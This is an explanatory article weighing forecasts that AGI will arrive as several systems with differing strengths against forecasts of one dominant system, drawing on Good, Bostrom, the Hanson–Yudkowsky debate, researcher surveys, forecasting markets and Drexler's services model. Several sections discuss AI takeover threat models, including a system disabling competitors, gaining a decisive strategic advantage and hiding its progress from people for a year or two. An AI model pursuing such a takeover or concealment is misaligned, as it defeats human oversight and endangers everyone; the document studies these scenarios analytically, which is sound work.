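# Several AGI systems with different strengths, or one dominant system

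## What the forecast says and what it is set against

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Much of the writing about it assumes that one such system will arrive first, improve itself too fast for anyone to keep up, and determine the future on its own. Some researchers instead expect several AGI systems from different developers to run at the same time, each better than the others at some kinds of work. A safety plan for one system that nobody can overrule has little in common with a plan for a dozen that compete and trade.

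Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Definitions still vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems out of 100, with ten points for each of ten cognitive domains, and a full score means AGI. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken, earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Such a pattern of strengths and weaknesses is an ability profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the Google DeepMind paper by Burnell and colleagues, proposes profiling every system by measuring what share of a sample of adults the system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties.

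Neither scheme requires general systems to be alike. Hendrycks and colleagues give no extra marks for performing better than an educated adult, so two systems could both score 100 even if one is much better at mathematics and the other much better at reading people.

### Three claims in one forecast

The forecast of several AGI systems with different strengths bundles three claims, and each can be true or false separately:

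1. Several general systems exist at once.
2. Their ability profiles differ in shape.
3. None of them dominates the others for long.

A toy example shows how the claims come apart. Four imaginary systems take tests in three subjects, and higher scores are better.

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 9 |

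If we first leave out D, A is best at mathematics, B at programming and C at negotiation. C has the lowest total score, 18 against 20 for each of the others, so it ranks last by average, but it is still the best choice for anyone who needs a negotiator. No system is best at everything, and all three claims hold as long as the scores stay roughly the same.

Now D is released and beats A, B and C on every test. There are still several systems, and their profiles still differ, since D's scores are more even across the tests than the others' are. But D now dominates, and a customer who can get it at the same price has no reason to use anything else. Counting the systems, or showing that their strengths vary, therefore does not establish whether one of them leads on every test.

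Systems can also coexist without any of them dominating even if their strengths don't differ, as would happen if three systems each scored 7 on everything. A system with scores of 4.5, 3 and 2.5 has half of A's score in each area, so it is a weaker version of A and adds no variety.

"For long" is the vaguest phrase in the forecast. A three-month lead for D would matter little if A's developer then caught up, but far more if D's owner could use those months to make catching up impossible. The rival forecast describes how that could happen.

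### How one system could end up alone

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Suppose a machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for this loop, in which each AI does the research that produces a better one. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

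Good's machine starts out better than people at everything, but the loop needs only skill at AI research. If programming in the toy table stands for that skill, B could start the loop while still a mediocre negotiator, then use the gains to improve its weak areas. One system could therefore take over even if the systems start with different strengths, as long as one of those strengths is AI research.

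Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats it as a question of how much further improvement each improvement produces. He compares this to the multiplication factor *k* in nuclear physics, which is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. A reaction dies out if *k* is below one. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was only 1.0006, but the neutron count still doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the pile down.

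Yudkowsky sketches three futures for AI along the same scale. With *k* below one, self-improvement dies out. For example, if the gain from an amount of work *w* grows only as log(*w*), reinvesting the gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly more. With a million units of work and natural logarithms, the first round returns about 13.8, and reinvesting that adds roughly 0.00001. With *k* slightly above one, AI speeds up the whole world economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky roughly attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long-running debate. With *k* well above one and quick reinvestment, the first system to reach that point improves itself enormously before anyone else can react. Yudkowsky defends this third case, which is called a "hard takeoff".

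Even a fast takeoff can produce several AGI systems if several developers go through it together. Whether they do depends on how far one developer is ahead of the next, compared with the length of the takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this comparison central in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose argument Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7*. If two projects follow the same path six months apart and the path takes ten years, the follower has covered 95 per cent of the time needed when the leader finishes. If the path takes one month, the follower has not yet started. According to Grace's summary, leading projects in some historical cases were ahead of their pursuers by a few months to a few years, so on Bostrom's reasoning a takeoff much shorter than that would probably have a single winner. Leaks, imitation and government seizure could all narrow the gap.

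Being first does not guarantee dominance. That would take what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) defines this more exactly, requiring an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make. D's one-point margins in the toy table fall far short of that. In a reply printed alongside Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a team with a hundred-billion-dollar budget would need only a hundredfold jump.

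The holder must also choose to use the advantage. Human groups might hesitate out of scruple or fear of failure, but Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be less restrained. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) grants that a superintelligence able to disable its competitors could gain permanent control after a fast takeoff, but denies that any of this is certain. That seems right but incomplete. For the rival forecast to come true, improvement must compound, the lead must outlast the takeoff, the resulting advantage must be decisive, and its holder must act on it. If each of these four conditions had a 70 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the forecast would have a 24 per cent chance of coming true. These figures are invented, and raising the chance for each condition to 95 per cent would give 81 per cent overall.

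### What a singleton is

The chain ends in a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

A singleton need not be an AI. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. A moral code could also qualify if everyone followed it and it effectively enforced itself. A singleton could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

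Several AGI systems and a singleton can exist in the same world. A world government that licensed three AGI systems with different strengths, and could switch off any of them, would be a singleton. Bostrom considered it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states to international institutions. Someone could agree with him and still expect decades of rivalry among AI systems before that happens. The forecast of several systems conflicts only with the narrower prediction that one AI system, or whoever controls it, will get far ahead of all the others.

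The usual terms for that contrast are unipolar, where one superintelligent system shapes the future, and multipolar, where several do. *Superintelligence 17*, a later instalment of the same reading group on Bostrom's book, describes a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world, and names Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that this is the likelier result.

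Takahashi describes two ways that several systems could come to coexist. In his multipolar scenario, a takeover is technically possible, but treaties or other outside pressures hold the systems back before any of them gains a decisive advantage. In his ecosystem scenario, improvement runs into limits before any system gains such an advantage, and many systems come to depend on one another. The difference affects how long the several systems would last. Because a treaty can collapse, Takahashi does not rule out a later singleton in the multipolar scenario. A physical limit on self-improvement, however, would continue to protect the weaker systems whatever their owners did.

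The debate goes back to the early days of computing. In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and eventually take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good described an early version of the intelligence explosion in 1959. His fuller 1965 paper included a forecast, reproduced on organism.earth, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the century. Bostrom published his definition of a singleton in 2005, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, and *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Takahashi's scenarios first appeared in Japanese in 2018. The proposals for scoring general systems domain by domain date from 2025 and 2026.

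### What counts as one system

All three claims assume that we can tell where one system ends and the next begins, which is hard with present AI. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that sets out to fix a slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents built on a third. It is unclear whether the eighteen identical assistants are one actor or eighteen, and whether the other company's model should be counted with them.

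Philosophers who ask where an AI mind is located face the same difficulty. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out the candidates that David Chalmers considered in 2025, including the model (the architecture and its trained parameters) and the instance (a particular running copy). Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last. The choice changes the count even for a single chat. If a service switches from a standard model to a reasoning model halfway through, the chat has used two models in one thread.

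Three cases show how far the counts can diverge.

| Case | By trained model | By ability profile | By goals and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model run as a million copies for a million customers | 1 | 1, or more if customers add different tools | Up to 1,000,000 |
| A family of three models under one company's direction | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A network of five different models at work on one task | 5 | 1 for the network, 5 for its parts | 1 if they share a goal, up to 5 if not |

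The natural way to tell whether systems have different strengths is to compare their profiles. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any tools and modules its developer has built in, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and customers never use the model alone. They concede that the same model looks more intelligent with better tools and modules, as a person does with a calculator. Under this approach, a network of models has its own profile, which may be more general than that of any member. This possibility is known as patchwork AGI.

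Counting systems by their goals and who controls them matters more for dominance. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna takes the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are happy so long as either gets her way, they are in effect one agent, and punishing one of them achieves nothing. Yudkowsky similarly uses "agency" to include well-coordinated groups. Grace makes the converse point that all the instances of one AI could together outperform the whole of humanity and still hold no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control them and they do not act as a unit.

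A simple count of systems also misleads in the other direction. If one system did 95 per cent of all AI work and forty others shared the remainder, there would be forty-one systems but little competition. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) discusses adding up the computation performed, which avoids having to count individuals. Applied to rival systems, this measure would show the imbalance, but not who controlled them.

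The number of systems, counted by goals, can also change without anyone building or deleting a model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that competing companies and nations may each build a system to represent their own interests if they cannot agree on a shared one, and that these systems might then negotiate a common utility function, a single scale of value that they would all pursue. Their abilities could stay as different as A's and B's, but they would act as one system in deciding the future if they kept to the agreement.

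## What AGI researchers have said in surveys and in print

The annual AGI conferences are for the minority of AI researchers who want to build general intelligence directly rather than systems for particular tasks, so they are a natural place to look for people who expect several AGI systems with different strengths. Pollsters questioned attendees in 2009, 2011 and 2012 but did not ask how many AGI systems there would be, so the polls cannot confirm that many of these researchers hold this view. More direct evidence comes from individual researchers' writing, one small poll of AI researchers, and forecasting sites, where the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded.

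### Three conference polls

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and the others ranged from independent researchers to a patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. According to Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* (2010), the team adapted the questionnaire from several earlier ones, in particular one that had collected expert judgements about aerosols and the climate.

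Participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the median dates for a 50% chance as 2030 for the third-grade test, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Nobel-level science.

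Individual participants disagreed about the order of the milestones, agreeing only that none would come after superhuman AI. One thought Nobel-level science would be easier than the Turing test, since a machine that clever would have to hide its superiority to pass for a person. Another thought that both required the same intelligence, but that the Turing test also required faking human irrationality and emotion. A third pointed out that a machine might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing, without being as intelligent as a child.

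These researchers evidently did not expect AI to gain abilities in the order that people do. This is some evidence that an early AGI might be brilliant at some things and poor at others. But the dispute was about AI in general, and nobody asked whether rival systems would have different strengths and weaknesses.

The participants' preference for combining several approaches also doesn't show whether they expected one dominant system or several. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that a majority favoured an integrative approach over one centred on a particular technique. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the choices included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, and a design that combined several of these. All of these concern how a system is built internally, so someone who expected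 one machine to combine them all and then surpass every other system could have voted with the majority.

A few participants did want variety among projects. They recommended giving modest sums to groups with different approaches, and opposed a single crash programme. Several mentioned well-funded efforts that had followed one paradigm and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Spreading the money would keep more developers in the race, but one of them could still win.

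AI Impacts' list of standard questions includes none on whether there would be one AGI or many. The closest was how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AGI to pass the Turing test. Only four participants gave the same estimate for all three, so most thought it mattered who came first. This fits a lasting lead slightly better than it fits many equally powerful systems, but it is weak evidence, because the first AGI could do a great deal of harm without dominating its successors.

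For the next poll, the writer James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed attendees only two questions after AGI-11, and 60 of the more than 200 people registered replied. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and about 85 per cent thought it would be good for humankind. Many respondents complained about the survey's structure and suggested more or different options. Each question let respondents define AGI themselves ("however I define it"), so either a single machine or a worldwide network could have counted.

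The AGI-12 answers come from Müller and Bostrom, who polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. One group had attended AGI-12 or a sister conference in Oxford, and 72 of its 111 members replied. The main questions were which research approaches were promising, when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence, and whether the effects would be good or bad.

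Answers about the time to superintelligence are indirect evidence about the number of systems. The median AGI attendee gave a 15 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 90 per cent chance that it would follow within thirty. If, as Bostrom argues, one system is less likely to dominate when the takeoff is long compared with the leader's lead, these answers leave several systems possible, though the attendees did not say that they expected them. A separate group, drawn from the 100 most-cited authors in AI, gave lower medians of 5 and 50 per cent.

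### What Goertzel and Hibbard expect

Ben Goertzel helped run two of these polls and has long argued for AI made up of many parts with many owners. In *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*, Montes and Goertzel (2019) complain that a few giant corporations dominate the field. They say that small developers cannot find customers, businesses without capital cannot develop their own AI, and a lack of common standards keeps programs from working together. They propose an open market in which AI programs trade on a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single party controls. They argue that this would let AIs coordinate and so help AI develop into AGI.

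In remarks published by Big Think, Goertzel describes AIs that compete to provide services but also link up, until the network becomes "a society and economy of minds" and a kind of mind itself. This is patchwork AGI, which counts as one system when classified by ability profile, even if its members have very different strengths.

Even if all of this is right, one such network could still outgrow every rival. Shared ownership would make that winner less like a dictator, but there would still be only one AGI. Goertzel also has a stake in the idea. He is chief executive of SingularityNET, which runs a network of this kind, and chairman of the Artificial General Intelligence Society, according to the Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel* profile. Montes and Goertzel use SingularityNET as their case study.

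Bill Hibbard, another regular at the conferences, writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that it is "possible, even likely" that there will be multiple superintelligent systems, each serving its own owners or clients. In a later section on the choice between one system and many, he doubts that anyone could enforce a single system in a world of competing corporations and nations, even if a single system were better.

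He also says the systems might differ because each could develop a more detailed model of the part of the world its owner controls. For instance, a shipping company's AI would model ports and weather in detail, while a hospital group's would model patients, even if both started from the same design. That advantage would last only as long as the owners kept their data private.

Hibbard expects the systems to be unequal, though. He thinks wealth will buy intelligence and intelligence will produce more wealth, so the gap between minds will widen quickly. He compares them to trucks, ships and computers, whose largest examples are orders of magnitude bigger than the average, and writes of a future with "the largest brain or brains dominating society". Hibbard supports the idea of several systems with different profiles, but his prediction counts against the view that none of them will dominate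 for long.

### The Emerj poll

Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* addresses the question much more directly. Emerj, an AI market research firm, interviewed 32 AI researchers with doctorates about whether AI would unite or fragment as it developed, and why. The article is undated, but it mentions the dispute over 5G networks and groups some answers under 2021 to 2035, which suggests it appeared around 2020.

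About 58 per cent of respondents expected a fragmented future, with many separate AIs that have competing goals or entirely different jobs. Another 21 per cent expected a united future, in which one intelligence, or a group of AIs acting as a single agent, would direct world affairs. The remaining 21 per cent said neither or both.

Those percentages fit 24 answers, split 14, 5 and 5, as do the smaller percentages in the article. They don't fit 32, because 18 answers out of 32 would be 56 per cent and 19 would be 59. Eight of the interviewees are therefore probably missing from the count. If just two of the 14 had answered differently, there would have been no majority for fragmentation. Even with a random sample of 24 AI researchers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share choosing fragmentation would run from about 39 to 76 per cent. This sample wasn't random, because it consisted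 of people willing to be interviewed about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which computer intelligence surpasses ours.

The most common reason respondents gave, at 17 per cent of all responses, was that competition would keep AIs separate. Companies guard their intellectual property and compete for the same markets, and governments distrust one another. James Hughes thought a Chinese government AI was unlikely to merge with a Google or Russian one. Another 13 per cent of responses described AIs that would communicate, and perhaps cooperate, without merging. Robin Hanson's reason was that coordination is very hard.

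Other respondents expected fragmentation because they doubted that general AI was feasible or worth building. Roger Schank said that AI had always been about specialised intelligences, and that most of what a program knows about horse races would be no help in running a business. Andras Kornai expected specialised algorithms to beat people in one field after another, but nothing to surpass people in general intelligence. Emerj's commentary makes a similar argument on economic grounds, that narrow tools might be more profitable than general ones.

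Emerj counted all of these answers as fragmentation. But Kornai's prediction could come true in a world with excellent chess and tax programs and no AGI, so the share of respondents who expected several general systems must be smaller than 58 per cent. The article does not give that share. General-purpose language models now do mathematics, programming and translation with a single set of trained parameters, so the difficulty of moving between fields is a weaker reason to expect fragmentation than it was around 2020. The same change has not weakened the arguments from commercial and national rivalry.

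Those who expected unity disagreed about how it would come about. Roman Yampolskiy thought AI developers would converge on the best algorithms and shared data, leading to a unified superintelligence. Igor Baikalov thought intelligent systems would prefer the efficiency and stability of a single order. Eyal Amir expected a winner-takes-all market for data to eliminate small companies and leave only large ones. He described several surviving companies, so it is debatable whether his answer belongs under unity.

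The remaining respondents were either unsure or thought that merging and splitting would both continue. Charles Martin, whom Emerj quotes on the side of fragmentation, also expected that a widening range of problems would first produce a widening range of AI methods, which more encompassing methods might eventually unify. The poll doesn't capture this kind of view well, because someone who expects ten years of variety and then one winner could reasonably choose either "unite" or "fragment".

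Emerj's respondents who predicted unity mostly expected the singularity in the near to medium term, while those who predicted fragmentation gave a wider range of dates, which tended to be later. Among respondents who expected the transition to come through "intelligence creep", a slow and steady improvement, fragmentation was the most common answer and nobody chose unity.

The result for intelligence creep fits Bostrom's reasoning about leads and takeoffs. That reasoning doesn't explain the result about dates, because a singularity in 2030 could follow a slow takeoff and one in 2080 could follow a fast one. The most important test of the rival forecast would be whether people who expect an intelligence explosion also expect a single winner, but too few respondents chose that scenario for Emerj to draw any conclusion.

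### Forecasts of a single winner

On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* stood at 64 per cent in December 2025, apparently with 18 traders. This at first seems to contradict the Emerj majority. The market's wording comes from the researcher Jacy Anthis, who lists his personal probabilities in *My Answers to the Big Questions* (Anthis, 2021). He first gave this outcome 65 per cent, then raised it to 70 in February 2023 and 75 in November 2024. He said that both times he had come to expect AGI sooner.

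The figures are lower on Metaculus, a site where volunteers enter probabilities without betting. In *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), forecasters choose between a singleton and a multipolar world. They are even more sceptical in *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024), which concerns dominance of the world economy.

| What has to happen | Forecast | Date of the figure | Forecasters |
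|---|---|---|---|
| One superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before a second exists (Manifold) | 64% | December 2025 | About 18 |
| The same event, in the estimate of Anthis | 75% | Since November 2024 | 1 |
| Transformative AI results in a singleton (Metaculus) | 50% | October 2024 | 54 |
| The same question a year later (Metaculus) | 33% | November 2025 | 59 |
| One AI company dominates the world economy five years after AGI (Metaculus) | 3% | July 2025 | 58 |

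Much of the spread comes from differences in what each question counts as a yes. The Manifold question requires an AI to become more powerful than any single government, but such an AI could still lose to an alliance of governments, so a yes would not establish a decisive strategic advantage. The question about one company covers only businesses and only the first five years after AGI, whereas a singleton might take longer to form, or a state might seize the winning system. Even so, anyone who believes both the 33 and the 3 per cent has to think that most singletons would arise in ways like these.

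Jacob Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, quotes a Metaculus question that defines a "singleton" by its share of the economy. It resolves as yes if the most powerful AI system accounts for more than half of world economic output within five years of the first transformative AI. Forecasters put the probability at 45 per cent. Because the rule measures only output, a system could count as a singleton while obeying every court and regulator, and could fail to count even if it seized control of the world's armies. Pfau considers AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus much less likely to resolve neatly than most of those on Polymarket.

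The Metaculus figure for a singleton has also moved a long way, from 50 per cent in October 2024 to 33 per cent. The range displayed around the October figure ran from 17 to 74 per cent. When a few dozen people disagree that much, a handful of revised forecasts can shift the middle considerably, so the drop is poor evidence that informed opinion in general moved in 2025 towards expecting several systems.

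Anthis's estimates complicate the link between speed and a single winner in the Emerj poll. He gives a 70 per cent chance that takeoff will be slower than the midpoint of the "soft" and "hard" positions in the debate as it stood in 2021, and a 75 per cent chance of a single winner. These add up to 145 per cent, so he must give at least a 45 per cent chance to both happening together. He evidently thinks that a single winner can emerge even in a fairly slow takeoff.

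In the comments below the Manifold market, a trader with the username firstuserhere imagined two superintelligences that excel in partly different sets of domains, with neither covering everything that world domination would need. Anthis replied that a superintelligence has to be general, so an AI that was vastly superhuman in a single domain would not qualify. But he accepted that superintelligences need not be identical and that specialisation was relevant to the odds. Neither of them estimated how much it should change the odds.

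### Recent surveys of safety researchers

Surveys from 2026 bear on the question but do not settle it. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February, collected answers from 59 people who were due to attend a summit on existential risk. It defined AGI as an AI system "(or collection of systems)" that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave even odds of AGI by 2033. Either a single model or a collection of specialised systems could meet this definition, so the date is compatible with both.

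In the same survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on the danger of people using AI to take over. That shows concern about concentrated power, but people could use either one AI system or several to take over. The organisers also selected the respondents from a circle that, one critic in the comments estimated, represents perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety.

In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) invited readers of *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* to vote on whether multipolar worlds would "compete away" more than 90 per cent of the value that would otherwise survive. The question is about how bad such a world would be, so a reader could agree strongly and still think a singleton far more likely. One commenter, Dawn Drescher, described a multipolar world as the one "we're steering towards", but others discussed only the consequences.

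Interviews have provided more detail than any of the polls on how AGI systems' strengths and weaknesses might vary. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports the views of 17 AI safety experts interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024. David Krueger speculated that the first human-level AI might consist of many different neural networks that talk to each other and sometimes work as one, which is similar to Goertzel's view. Ryan Greenblatt thought it plausible, at around 40 per cent, that the first systems to automate most human labour would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others.

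Richard Ngo observed that AI is very good at short tasks and gets worse as tasks grow longer, and he expected this to still be true of the first human-level systems. He said that by the time an AI could work alone for a month, it would already have published a number of theoretical physics papers. This pattern would make each system uneven, but it wouldn't give different systems different strengths. If one system scored 10 on five-minute tasks and 4 on month-long tasks, and its rival scored 8 and 3, both would fit Ngo's description, and the first would still be better at both kinds of task.

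## Arguments from how intelligence and innovation work

Commercial rivalry was the most common reason Emerj's respondents gave for expecting several AIs. In alternating blog posts in 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated the more basic questions of what ability consists of and whether one project could keep it to itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

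### Many small pieces or a few deep insights

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools all help improve one another. It improves them in secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because an effective tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and those insights usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

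Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to weak feedback. Better tools made the engineers somewhat more productive but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI could improve its own thinking.

Hanson eventually traced the disagreement to the difference between a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and its content, meaning its many small, modular ones. In a program that diagnoses illness, the general method for weighing evidence would be architecture, and the thousands of links between symptoms and diseases would be content. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards that let them exchange it, the whole industry could grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. A small team could get far ahead only if architecture matters most and the team quickly finds many powerful improvements to it.

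Hanson roughly estimated how many insights a project would need. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, which he thought nowhere near enough. He guessed that going from an unimportant AI to one that could take over the world meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or at least 66 doublings. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might need some years to reach a critical point. From there, growth of two to six orders of magnitude, or about 7 to 20 doublings, would bring it to nanotechnology, the ability to build machines molecule by molecule. Further growth would follow. The number of secret breakthroughs a project needs therefore depends heavily on whether some technology can make an AI powerful after far fewer doublings than Hanson assumed.

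Yudkowsky pointed to flaws in the human brain as evidence that large improvements were available. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and scientists spend most of their thinking time on false trails and distractions. He estimated that removing this waste alone would make the thinking part of science a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. His reply seems right. The flaws are good evidence that AI can far exceed human ability, but not that one team would find most of the improvements.

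Hanson's position also has a gap. Even if progress takes thousands of small insights, a company with thousands of human or AI researchers could produce them internally and keep them secret. His argument depends on the insights spreading, as well as on there being many of them.

### Whether rivals can share what they learn

Yudkowsky also argued directly against a world of AIs with different strengths, which he thought Hanson expected, though he warned that he might have Hanson's view wrong. In that world, each AI would have good judgement in its own field and none would be more capable overall than a person, but they would trade knowledge and skills and improve together.

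He had two main objections. The first was that skill at a demanding job depends on many general abilities. He compared an AI that could do only one such job to an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Research in biology, for instance, requires planning far ahead, forming new hypotheses and using abstract concepts, and a system that could do all of these could learn many other jobs.

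Yudkowsky's second objection was that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time each form their own concept of it, so neither can directly copy the other's thoughts into its own mind, even if both run the same code. Different designs make this harder. Any AIs that could understand and adapt one another's improvements would already be capable of AI research, and he thought one of them should have begun improving itself rapidly by then. Improvements would therefore stay inside the system that made them and compound there.

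In reply, Hanson said new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of styles and then converge. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As standards settle, competitors work on small variations of the accepted design, and people who keep using odd standards end up on the margins. He thought AI designs in 2008 were incompatible because academics gained more from writing papers than from building systems that worked together. He also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture would produce human-level intelligence.

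Later developments in AI support parts of both positions. Large language models learn from huge amounts of fairly raw text, and a single model can work in many fields. That counts against Hanson's remark about raw data and supports Yudkowsky's point about toasters. But Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need less data and computing than a person, and these models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Most developers have also settled on versions of one architecture, the transformer, much as Hanson's account of standards would predict.

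The source of recent progress also supports Hanson's view. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. It attributes this largely to many incremental changes that add up, and less to breakthroughs like the transformer.

### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2013

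Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky asked why the most advanced country does not keep pulling further ahead, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at 3, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already worked out. At those rates, a follower with an economy half the leader's size would catch up in about fifteen years. Early humans, by contrast, pulled steadily ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. Several AI projects could stay close together if their improvements spread as knowledge does between countries, but probably not if each project's improvements stay within it.

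Yudkowsky set out an extreme version of each case. In the local one, a few secretive projects use incompatible designs. One project finds a basic improvement that the others lack, and a late spurt in its growth turns a seven-day lead into one that nobody can close. In the global one, many similar AIs exchange improvements, so each gets most of its progress from outside, and an innovator earns more by selling a discovery than by keeping it. Yudkowsky compared this to Stephen King selling each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping it to himself.

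Whether an inventor should sell a discovery depends on how fast they could exploit it alone. Suppose a new training method would save its inventor $100 million a year, and ten other firms would each pay $50 million for it. Selling brings in $500 million, and the inventor can still use the method. But if keeping it secret would let the inventor capture a $10 billion market before anyone else caught up, they would earn more by not selling. In Yudkowsky's extreme case, a trick brings superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds of its discovery, and no rational owner whose goals differ from its rivals' would sell it at any price.

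He still leaned towards the local case, mainly because he expected self-improvement to yield very large returns. He relied less on the incompatibility of AI designs. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. This and Hanson's argument about standards persuaded him that the global case was "not completely unthinkable". He added that the balance might be close enough for policy to decide it. A reader who expects modest returns from self-improvement therefore has little reason left to accept his conclusion.

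Rivals may also have time to respond. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* points out that they only need to block a takeover, which usually takes less time than achieving one. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and the United States still did not gain control of the world. This argument is reasonable if a breakthrough takes years to turn into power, but it is weaker if AI shortens that interval to weeks.

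Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about an intermediate case. Yudkowsky said his argument would work just as well with a takeoff of two years as with one of a week. Hanson observed that if people noticed the AI after the first year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a secret for two years would be difficult but not unprecedented.

### Drexler's services and the demand for general agents

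K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, rejected the picture of advanced AI as a single mind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed a model he called comprehensive AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* page defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service takes a document, returns it in another language and stops, whereas an agent with the open-ended goal of making a company rich has no natural stopping point.

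Drexler starts from the premise that people value AI systems for the tasks they perform, and that different tasks call for different abilities. He argues that developers can best build broad ability by combining services that each do one thing well. Developing a new service is itself a task, so AI can do that too. The network of services can then become a patchwork AGI, because it can produce a new service whenever someone needs one.

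Drexler expects recursive self-improvement to happen across many tools and development teams as AI speeds up AI research, not within a single agent that rewrites itself. Somebody could still build a self-improving general agent, and he expects that to become easier. But by the time somebody did, the world would probably already have superintelligent AI services, so the agent would have no great lead over everyone else.

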